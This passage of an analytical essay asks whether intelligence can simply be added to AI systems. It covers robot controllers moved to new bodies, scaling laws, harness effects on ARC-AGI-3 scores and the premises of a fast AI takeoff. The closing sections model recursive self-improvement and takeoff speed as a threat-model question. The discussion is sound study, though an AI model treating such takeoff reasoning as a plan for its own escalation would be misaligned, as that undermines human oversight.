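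Each predictor masters more kinds of environment than the one above it, so generality comes in degrees, even though none is good at everything. The person's ranking is a little generous. Many people expect tails after a long run of heads, and few can keep an exact count of 225 flips. They can match the rule with a pencil and Laplace's formula, but a pencil is the kind of outside help that Chollet says human intelligence depends on.

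The first column also supports him on one point, which is that general learners need experience of a particular environment before they do well in it. Only the fixed predictor is right from the start, and it is right about just one coin. The others have to see some flips first.

### Some adaptation or a great deal

The exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky mixes the question of whether a mind needs any experience of a new body or environment with the question of whether it needs so much that progress would be slow. Yudkowsky accepts that it needs some, and calls this a mathematical truth. Chollet's conclusion holds only if a mind needs a great deal of experience, and his examples don't establish how much it needs. Yudkowsky asks what it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus body.

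He suggests that a brain with built-in expectations might resemble Laplace's rule with some imaginary flips already counted. If it starts with 72 heads and 26 tails, its first prediction for heads is 73/100. Suppose the real coin lands heads 7% of the time. If exactly 7% of the flips are heads, its predictions compare with those of the ordinary rule as follows.

| Real flips seen | Ordinary rule | Rule with built-in expectations |
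|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.077 |

The built-in expectations don't prevent learning, but they make it about a hundred times slower. A rule with these expectations needs 10,000 flips to become as accurate as the ordinary rule is after 100. How serious the delay is depends on what each flip stands for. At one flip a second, 10,000 flips take less than three hours. If each flip stands for a day of practice with a real body, they take about 27 years. We can't tell from the theorem or the octopus which is more realistic, so we need to measure actual learners in actual bodies.

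### Moving a controller to a new robot

Robotics provides the closest existing test of the portability claim, because engineers now train one model on data from several robots and then try it on other robots. Most such models are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually start from a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet.

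Data from robots with different bodies can help a robot learn, apparently most when it has little data of its own. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an early model, RT-1-X, that learned from many robots. It beat the original method in four of five settings with little data, but in settings with plenty of data it did no better than a model trained for that particular robot.

Controllers trained on many robots often work less well on new ones than that training suggests. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, tested several publicly available models on three robot arms that were new to the models. All of them scored zero on the new arms, though one worked well on a familiar robot. Even a different gripper or a moved camera can make such a model fail.

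Their own model did much better. During training it learned both to produce movements and to describe them in ordinary words, such as "move left 5 cm". On the three new arms, it succeeded in more than half of its attempts on average, without any practice on them. The researchers also trained rival versions with the same design and data but different ways of representing movement, and the best of these succeeded about half as often. How well a controller transfers to new bodies therefore depends partly on how it represents movement, which is a matter of organisation, as the algorithm view would predict.

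The bodies in this test were fairly similar, since all three were single arms with grippers. *Cloak* (2026) describes trials of a LAP model on more unusual hands. With one robotic hand, it failed to grasp a block and moved to the bowl without it. With another gripper, it never lined up correctly to pick up a towel. The commands were suitable, but the unfamiliar look of the hand in the camera image spoiled the robot's aim. These failures are a modest version of Chollet's point about brains that expect human hands, though *Cloak* removed much of the problem with a fairly simple change, masking the hand in the image.

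Other results without new data are similarly mixed. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports 43.3% success over 1,000 attempts on ten robots, against 7.1% for the best rival. Success was about 61% on the groups of tasks concerned with positions and objects, but only 15% on those concerned with different goals and 18% on those with longer sequences. *RDT2* (2026) describes a model trained on human demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and no robot data. On unfamiliar robots, it could do simple tasks such as wiping a table or pressing a button, although its success rate was "not high". Zha and colleagues point out that the new robots, though their arms were different, had to use the same gripper and wrist camera as the human demonstrators.

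### How much practice a new body takes

A small amount of data from a new robot can greatly improve a model's performance on it. In a simulated test in *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025), models trained on 1,000 demonstrations of one robot arm moving objects were then tested on an arm from another manufacturer. The paper's own method kept a high success rate from the start, while the alternatives at first failed completely. After 50 demonstrations on the new arm, an alternative based on hand position recovered to about its earlier success rate. Methods based on joint angles did worst, probably because the same angles put a different arm's hand in a different place.

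On harder tasks, a model with a good start still has a lot to learn. Zha and colleagues gave their model 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack with one of the new arms, and it then got about halfway through the task on average. Rival models needed roughly 50 demonstrations to do as well. A model can also learn from video of another body. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), 10 to 20 minutes of video of a different robot raised a two-armed robot's average progress on unfamiliar tasks from 38.3% to 55.4%. The robot in the video also had two arms and similar grippers, and video of people helped less.

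The widest comparison is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on four robots: a cheap single arm, a research-grade single arm, a pair of arms and a humanoid that can walk. Each robot had five tasks. For each task, every model was given the same 100 demonstrations and then tested 25 times. These are the average success rates.

| Model | Cheap arm | Research arm | Two arms | Humanoid |
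|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

This resembles the invented household with two robots and two controllers, but the scores are real, and the gains clearly don't add. Replacing G0.5 with GR00T N1.7 raises the success rate by 42 points on the cheap arm and lowers it by 55 points on the pair of arms. No rescaling of the scores would remove this reversal. The researchers stopped GR00T N1.7 early on one two-armed task for safety and counted the missing trials as failures, but it would be far behind G0.5 even without that task.

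The robots also had different tasks, so the body may not be responsible for all of the interaction. The humanoid's tasks included carrying a box and loading a washing machine, which are probably harder than stacking bowls, so its complete lack of success can't be explained by its shape alone. The models did make some progress, meeting between 13% and 23% of the progress criteria on average.

The same table supports a limited version of the separability claim. On the pair of arms, replacing GR00T N1.7 with π0.5 raised success from 20% to 93.6%, while the robot, its cameras, the tasks and the demonstrations stayed the same. The controller had evidently been limiting the robot's performance. On the humanoid, changing the controller did not change the number of completed tasks, so either something else was missing or none of the five controllers was good enough.

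### Practising on a thousand bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a system close to Yudkowsky's imaginary MotorCortex Zero, at least for walking. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying their limb size, number of knees and how far their joints could bend. They trained a separate controller for each robot, then trained a single network to imitate the controllers of about 80% of the robots and tested it on the remaining robots. The network received a description of each body's joints, so it didn't have to learn the body's structure by trial and error.

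The more bodies the network had trained on, the better it controlled new ones. Collecting more data from a small set of bodies soon stopped helping. The benefit of adding bodies levelled off after about 100 for robots with four or six legs, but for humanoids it was still growing at the largest number tested. A controller trained on only a few bodies is a little like the fixed guess of 0.73, and training it on more varied bodies makes it more like Laplace's rule.

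The network also worked on two real robots it had never controlled. A four-legged robot walked over grass and cobblestones, and when the researchers restricted one of its knees, it limped but remained stable. A humanoid robot walked on a flat laboratory floor, but less well. Training the separate controllers took about five days on 160 graphics processors, and training the single network took another week. Yudkowsky's figure of three days was therefore not a wild guess for walking, but both real robots resembled some of the simulated ones, and an octopus would not have resembled any of them.

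### Plans travel better than movements

Some parts of a robot's task depend on its body much less than others. In an example from *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a drone and a wheeled robot may have the same goal of inspecting an area, but the drone can approach from above while the wheeled robot has to steer around obstacles. The two robots can share knowledge of the goal, but often not specific motion commands.

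If intelligence can be separated from body and surroundings, a general AI system that knows a lot about the world might do surprisingly well with a robot it was never trained on. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 in homes, offices and factories, on tasks that people there made up. The general systems made more progress than specialised robot models in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265, and the rest were ties. On average, Grok 4.7 did worse than the specialised models it was compared with, but the other two did better.

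This is the best evidence here for the portability claim, because the specialised models had a version trained for each robot and these three systems did not. But no system of either kind completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category, and success across all systems fell from 30.7% on the easiest tasks to 0.4% on the hardest. The general systems also controlled the robots through an interface that the researchers had built, similar to the console in Yudkowsky's example.

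Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that success rates leave out this kind of work. Before a shared model can run on a new robot, someone may have to align the cameras, match the model's commands to the motors and adjust how hard the gripper presses. During the tests, someone may have to stop the robot before it breaks something and put everything back afterwards. They checked nine groups of published methods and couldn't find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries for seven of them. They propose plotting a robot's performance against the work done to adapt the model to it, which would directly measure what Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Few papers report enough to draw such a curve, and the 20, 50 or 100 demonstrations that a model needed on a new body are only part of the work of moving it there.

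## Whether adding computing power adds intelligence to AI systems

A language model has no gripper to adjust or camera to align, so the simplest thing to add to it is computing power. Developers have added an enormous amount, and the results are the best modern argument for the substance view, which holds that intelligence can simply be added. If more processors reliably make a model better at nearly everything, then adding computing power looks a lot like adding intelligence.

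### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what they know about the subject. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in a little more time than a typical project takes. Sutton gives the example of the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to build in a human understanding of the game.

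On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the lesson to language. He quotes a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. As far as Alexander knew, OpenAI had used no insights from linguistics, yet its "giant blob" got better at many tasks at once.

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured how capability rises with computing power in three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family shared a training recipe but differed in how much computing power was used to train them. On average, ten times as much computing power raised a model's capability by about 0.39 points, with figures for the families ranging from about 0.28 to 0.46. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the same scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the average gain was more than a third of the difference between them. The scale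 combines 38 benchmarks, so the gain was not limited to one narrow skill.

Sutton's essay gives the substance view less support than it first appears to. The writer Michael Nielsen summarizes the methods that keep winning as "notably search and learning", and both are procedures. Sutton also argues that the contents of a mind are too complex to write in by hand, and that researchers should build only methods that can discover them. That is advice about which algorithm to choose. Faster computers would have done little for Cyc, because its method relied on hand-typed statements and had no good way to turn extra computing into extra knowledge.

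### What a tenfold increase buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it. The best known dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated.

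| Constant | What it stands for | 2022 fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Error that no amount of size or data removes | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | Scale of the error due to limited size | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | How quickly that error shrinks as the model grows | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | Scale of the error due to limited data | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | How quickly that error shrinks as the data grow | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

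The corrected values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. Most of the mismatch came from rounding, since the 2022 paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. The rest arose because the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. One clue was that the 2022 paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

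The correction lowers the recommended amount of training data from about 70 tokens per parameter in the 2022 fit to about 20. DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model it trained to test its findings.

With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times as much computing power can make both the model and the data about 3.16 times as large. The predicted loss then falls to 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493, or about 1.921.

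The tenfold increase cuts the total error by less than 3%, but it removes a third of the error that size and data can remove. Another tenfold increase would cut the error by only 0.035, compared with 0.053 for the first. The first increase raises the typical probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next from 13.9% to 14.6%. Under the formula, that probability can't exceed 16.2%.

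That seems a small gain compared with the jump of a third of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The two measures are probably compatible, because any decent model can easily guess most tokens. The improvement may be concentrated in the few that depend on following a proof or remembering who did what in a story.

Even the corrected formula is a poor guide to much larger models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other values of the constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Curves that fit the existing data equally well gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. A developer can be fairly sure that more computing power will lower the loss, but not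 of how much is needed to reach a particular level.

### A different curve for each algorithm

The constants apply to one kind of network trained in one way. A different algorithm changes the curve, so adding computing power no longer produces the same improvement.

How much an AI system gains from added computing power can depend on its design. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the Transformer and the earlier standard, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. So giving an LSTM 30 times the computing power improved it about as much as a sevenfold increase would have improved a Transformer.

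This is the same interacting pattern as in the household with two robots, with computing power in place of the body. Neither the algorithm nor the processors have a fixed effect that can be added to the other's. How much computing power helps depends on how well the algorithm uses it, and an LSTM uses large amounts of it badly.

Other changes are additive. When the researchers compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several refinements made since 2017, the modern version's advantage was about the same at every size they tested. But the refinements overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from each change between an LSTM and a modern Transformer predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together achieved a 7.9-fold improvement.

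The interaction between algorithms and computing power also supports the view that adding computing power adds intelligence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a single good algorithm's advantage over its predecessor keeps growing as computing power increases, and that an observer could mistake this growth for a series of new discoveries. Most of the Transformer's advantage would not have appeared without the added computing power.

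### How quickly the algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that this computing requirement halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. They also found that growth in computing power contributed even more to the overall improvement.

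Later estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. The benchmark-stitching work by Ho and colleagues gives a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at successive models that reached a given level with less computing than any before them, and finds that the computing needed halved every two months. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected estimates with error bars that ranged from 1.1 to 300 a year. His own guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50, though he admitted that his guess might vary from day to day.

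The estimates vary so much because developers often keep their training figures secret, and because benchmarks become too easy for new models before anyone can use them to track progress for long. It is also unclear how much of the measured progress comes from algorithms. The 2024 analysis implied a total gain of about 22,000 times over the period. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times. When they extended their curves to the computing budgets of 2023, the gain was 3,360 times, and 88% of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. This extrapolation runs from experiments below 10¹⁸ operations to 10²³, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

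Better data is the other possible explanation for the gains in efficiency. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho does not find their designs different enough to explain that. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully selected and often machine-written text. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of the training computation.

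The role of training data does not clearly support either side of the dispute. Data comes from outside the model, as fertiliser comes from outside a plant, and a developer can train many models on the same collection. But data has improved mostly through better selection of text rather than greater quantity.

### A better model from a smaller training run

Before GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the previous one. GPT-5 produced better results than GPT-4.5, the model just before it, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it very likely used less training computation.

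Yet GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4.5, scoring 2.65 against 2.09 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. Judging by the average slope for the Llama families, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much computing power to achieve that improvement with the same recipe.

Developers had changed post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict ordinary text, and had begun using it to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer do about a tenth as much pre-training, the earlier stage, and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training do as well as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts the improvement on a par with the Transformer's, at least on some benchmarks.

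Computing power may matter more than this comparison suggests. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably spent more in total on developing GPT-5, because finding better training methods takes many experiments. Epoch AI cites projections in which OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's score is also for a setting in which it thinks for longer before answering, so some of the computation has moved from training to use. Commercial pressure seems to have left OpenAI no time to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs.

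Still, a customer who assumed that the model built with more computing power was more intelligent would have chosen wrongly. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

### One model, two harnesses

Because GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are different models, a sharper test would use the same model throughout and change only how the system around it works. In September 2026, ARC Prize published results that come close to this.

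François Chollet, the critic of the "brain in jar", co-founded the ARC Prize foundation. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games on a grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what each move does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Untrained people can solve every game.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success. On each level, the scoring formula divides the number of moves a human needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, capping the score at 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of an AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10, which scores 1%. The best models all scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%.

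A model needs a harness to play these games. A harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and steps during a task. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results with two harnesses.

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. These preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long, a step called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

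| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

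Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The most expensive of the twelve runs scored 35.2%, and the cheapest scored 98.6%. Since the price reflects how much text the model processed and produced, the difference in scores here did not come from using more computation.

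In July, OpenAI had explained the probable cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

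### Whose score it is

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, treats 99.9% as the model's own score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the model and a harness earned that score together, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also corrects the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets, including TNW, had printed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The gain is still 54.9 percentage points in six weeks of published results.

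There is a good case for crediting the model with the higher score, because the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and suggests no moves. It only lets Astra keep what it has already worked out, and OpenAI trains and sells its models to work this way. A tester who wiped a chess player's memory after each move would learn something about her note-taking but would badly underestimate her skill at chess.

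Chollet accepts part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any developer can use, provided the tester reports them and their cost. But ARC Prize still thinks a future AI with fully general abilities should succeed with the Standard harness too, and that a common interface is the only way to compare models from different companies on equal terms. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

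Both scores measure the model and harness together. Astra cannot be scored without a harness, because something has to show it the board and carry out its moves. One can estimate the model's share by holding the harness fixed, or the harness's share by holding the model fixed, but the two shares need not add up to the whole. Seeing how the model and harness interact would require testing Sol with the Provider Adapter on the same unpublished games. OpenAI's July test used the public games, so its 38.3% only suggests that good memory helps a weaker model by much less than it needs to finish the games.

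The squared scoring also makes the gap between the harnesses hard to interpret. An AI that solved every level but needed 26% more moves than the human baseline would score 63%. Some of the missing 37 points may therefore have been lost because the AI wasted moves while repeatedly reconstructing its plan, not because it couldn't understand the games.

A perfect score on these games does not prove general intelligence. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and says it is not claiming that Astra has reached general human-level ability. There was already reason for caution in July, when Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public while Anthropic was developing Opus 5. The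 difference would fit training on similar puzzles, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what data it used.

### The harness as something added

The harness evidence seems to support the algorithm view, since reorganising a system mattered more than giving it more computation. But it can also be read the other way, because engineers add a harness from outside to a finished model, without changing any of its billions of parameters. OpenAI tripled Sol's score by switching on two settings, which is a small and simple change. On these games, that supports the small-change claim and also a version of the separability claim, if the model is the thing whose surroundings change.

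Other harnesses have had similar effects on another company's model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its general-purpose harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, and TNW reports that the same model completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The Strands figure comes from a vendor advertising its own product and would need an independent check. If it is correct, then in July, when its official score was 30%, Opus 5 already had most of what it needed to finish the games.

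Robin Hanson's exception for artificial restrictions fits these cases well, since a memory that empties after every move is such a restriction. A better harness can remove it only once. On this reading, better harnesses cannot keep raising a model's intelligence, because the gain stops when the model's own abilities become the limit.

With harnesses that do more than preserve memory, another difficulty is telling where the added intelligence comes from. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The builders had evidently put their own understanding of the first game into the harness, and what they added did not transfer even to another grid game.

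A blank workspace transfers better across tasks. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra made its own tools: a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols, with a check that its predictions matched the board. ARC Prize counts the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers did not have even a scratch pad.

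The boundary between the model and the harness also changes over time. ARC Prize expects the best ideas in harnesses to move into the models themselves, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Users first added this technique from outside by asking a model to reason step by step before answering. Developers later made it part of the algorithm by training their models to do it unasked, which is how GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less computing power.

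## What a fast takeoff needs to be true

Proponents of a fast takeoff can make their argument without the word "intelligence". Good's feedback loop depends on one ability in particular, that of improving AI systems. With this ability in place of intelligence, the argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can compare this ability between one AI system and its successor.
2. AI systems with more of the ability make AI improve faster.
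3. The returns on improvement do not fall too fast.
4. Developers can install each improvement quickly.

If all four are true, AI systems will quickly become much better at improving AI. But a fast takeoff means that AI rises far above human level in general, and a system that is superb at speeding up training runs might still be mediocre at running a hospital. So the argument also needs some reason to think that getting better at improving AI makes a system better at everything else.

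### How much of the substance view the premises need

The comparison in the first premise assumes much less than the claim that intelligence is a single quantity. Suppose an AI system and its successor each get the same computers and one month to make a training method cheaper. If the first cuts the cost by 10% and the successor cuts it by 20%, the successor is better at the task, and we can say so without ranking either system against a gorilla. Improving AI takes many skills, such as programming, choosing experiments and finding errors in data, so someone still has to decide how much each skill counts. But that decision is less arbitrary than in a general ranking of minds, because a skill matters here only as far as it contributes to better AI.

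The second premise matches none of the four claims. Someone could accept all of the substance view and still think extra intelligence does little for AI research, perhaps because researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish.

The third premise can hold without the small-change claim, because a change can be large and complicated as long as it arrives soon. If AI systems rewrote ten million lines of code in an afternoon, for example, that could contribute to a fast takeoff. A one-line change to a learning method could be slower if a developer has to train a new model for three months to benefit from it.

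Quick installation requires a limited version of the separability claim. New chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff within months would have to come mainly from better software on existing computers. That software could otherwise depend on its surroundings, including the internet, laboratories and human staff. An improvement would only have to be portable enough to work in the next AI system, or at least to help build it.

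### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010) made a similar argument in three steps in *The Singularity*. People will build human-level AI, someone will extend it to AI more intelligent than any human, and this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed decades for each of the last two steps, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable. So one can accept his conclusion and still reject a fast takeoff.

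He counted speed separately from intelligence and gave an example in which both grow. Each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Almost all of the early change comes from speed. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

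The last step of his argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis alone doesn't make a takeoff fast. If every generation improved on the last by 10% and took three months, it would take 18 years to reach the 73rd, which would be about a thousand times as capable as the starting point.

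Chalmers recognised that the proportionality thesis could fail. A 10% increase might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Improvement could then continue forever without exceeding about 21% in total. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a similar objection. Chalmers replied in a second paper, *The Singularity*, that his argument sets a minimum size for every step. This answers the objection as a matter of logic, but the argument still relies on the proportionality thesis to explain why the steps should stay that large.

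### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) finds too little support for the hypothesis. Chalmers's evidence was that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that improvements would stay as large after many rounds.

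He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "the ability to improve AI systems" fixes this, but the example then provides no evidence, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. Today's AI systems have some of that ability, so they are a much better test of the revised premise than Turing is.

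Thorstad argues more broadly that the growth assumptions are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or 20 years at one doubling every two years. To do it in six months, AI would have to double in ability about every 18 days.

Thorstad argues against such growth on the grounds that good ideas tend to become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing their research effort, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, since the difficulty comes from the problems, regardless of who works on them.

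He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This is weaker evidence than the examples of drugs and chips because, as Ord noted about chess, a linear gain in ratings is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites proponents to name a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure, but proponents would still have to show that it is relevant to designing AI.

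### A growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often model the loop with a short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the ability to improve AI systems, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the initial speed, and r determines how the rate responds to A. Doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 2.8 if r is 1.5. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the equation gives these values:

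| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each gain speeds up the next so much that A grows without bound as a particular date approaches. When r is below 1, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

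The value of r determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as A increases, while k sets how fast growth starts. With r at 1.5 and k at only 0.1 per year, A would take almost six years to double and would not go to infinity until year 20. With r at 0.5 and k at 20 per year, A would be 36 times as high after six months. The first loop is explosive but slow to start, whereas the second could be a fast takeoff even though its growth rate keeps falling.

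### More researchers against harder ideas

The value of r depends on whether the number of AI researchers can grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Ord shows this with a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is the number of researchers, and the exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

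Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and progress slows in percentage terms. Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L doubles too. This adds 0.7 to the exponent r, raising it to 1.2.

Ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but only one leads to explosive growth. Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips therefore don't settle whether growth would be explosive, because a new drug does not produce more drug researchers. They are still a reason not to assume that r is above 1 without comparing the two exponents.

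The calculation also assumes that extra artificial researchers have enough computing power for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If a million artificial researchers had to share the same computers, most might spend their time waiting. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

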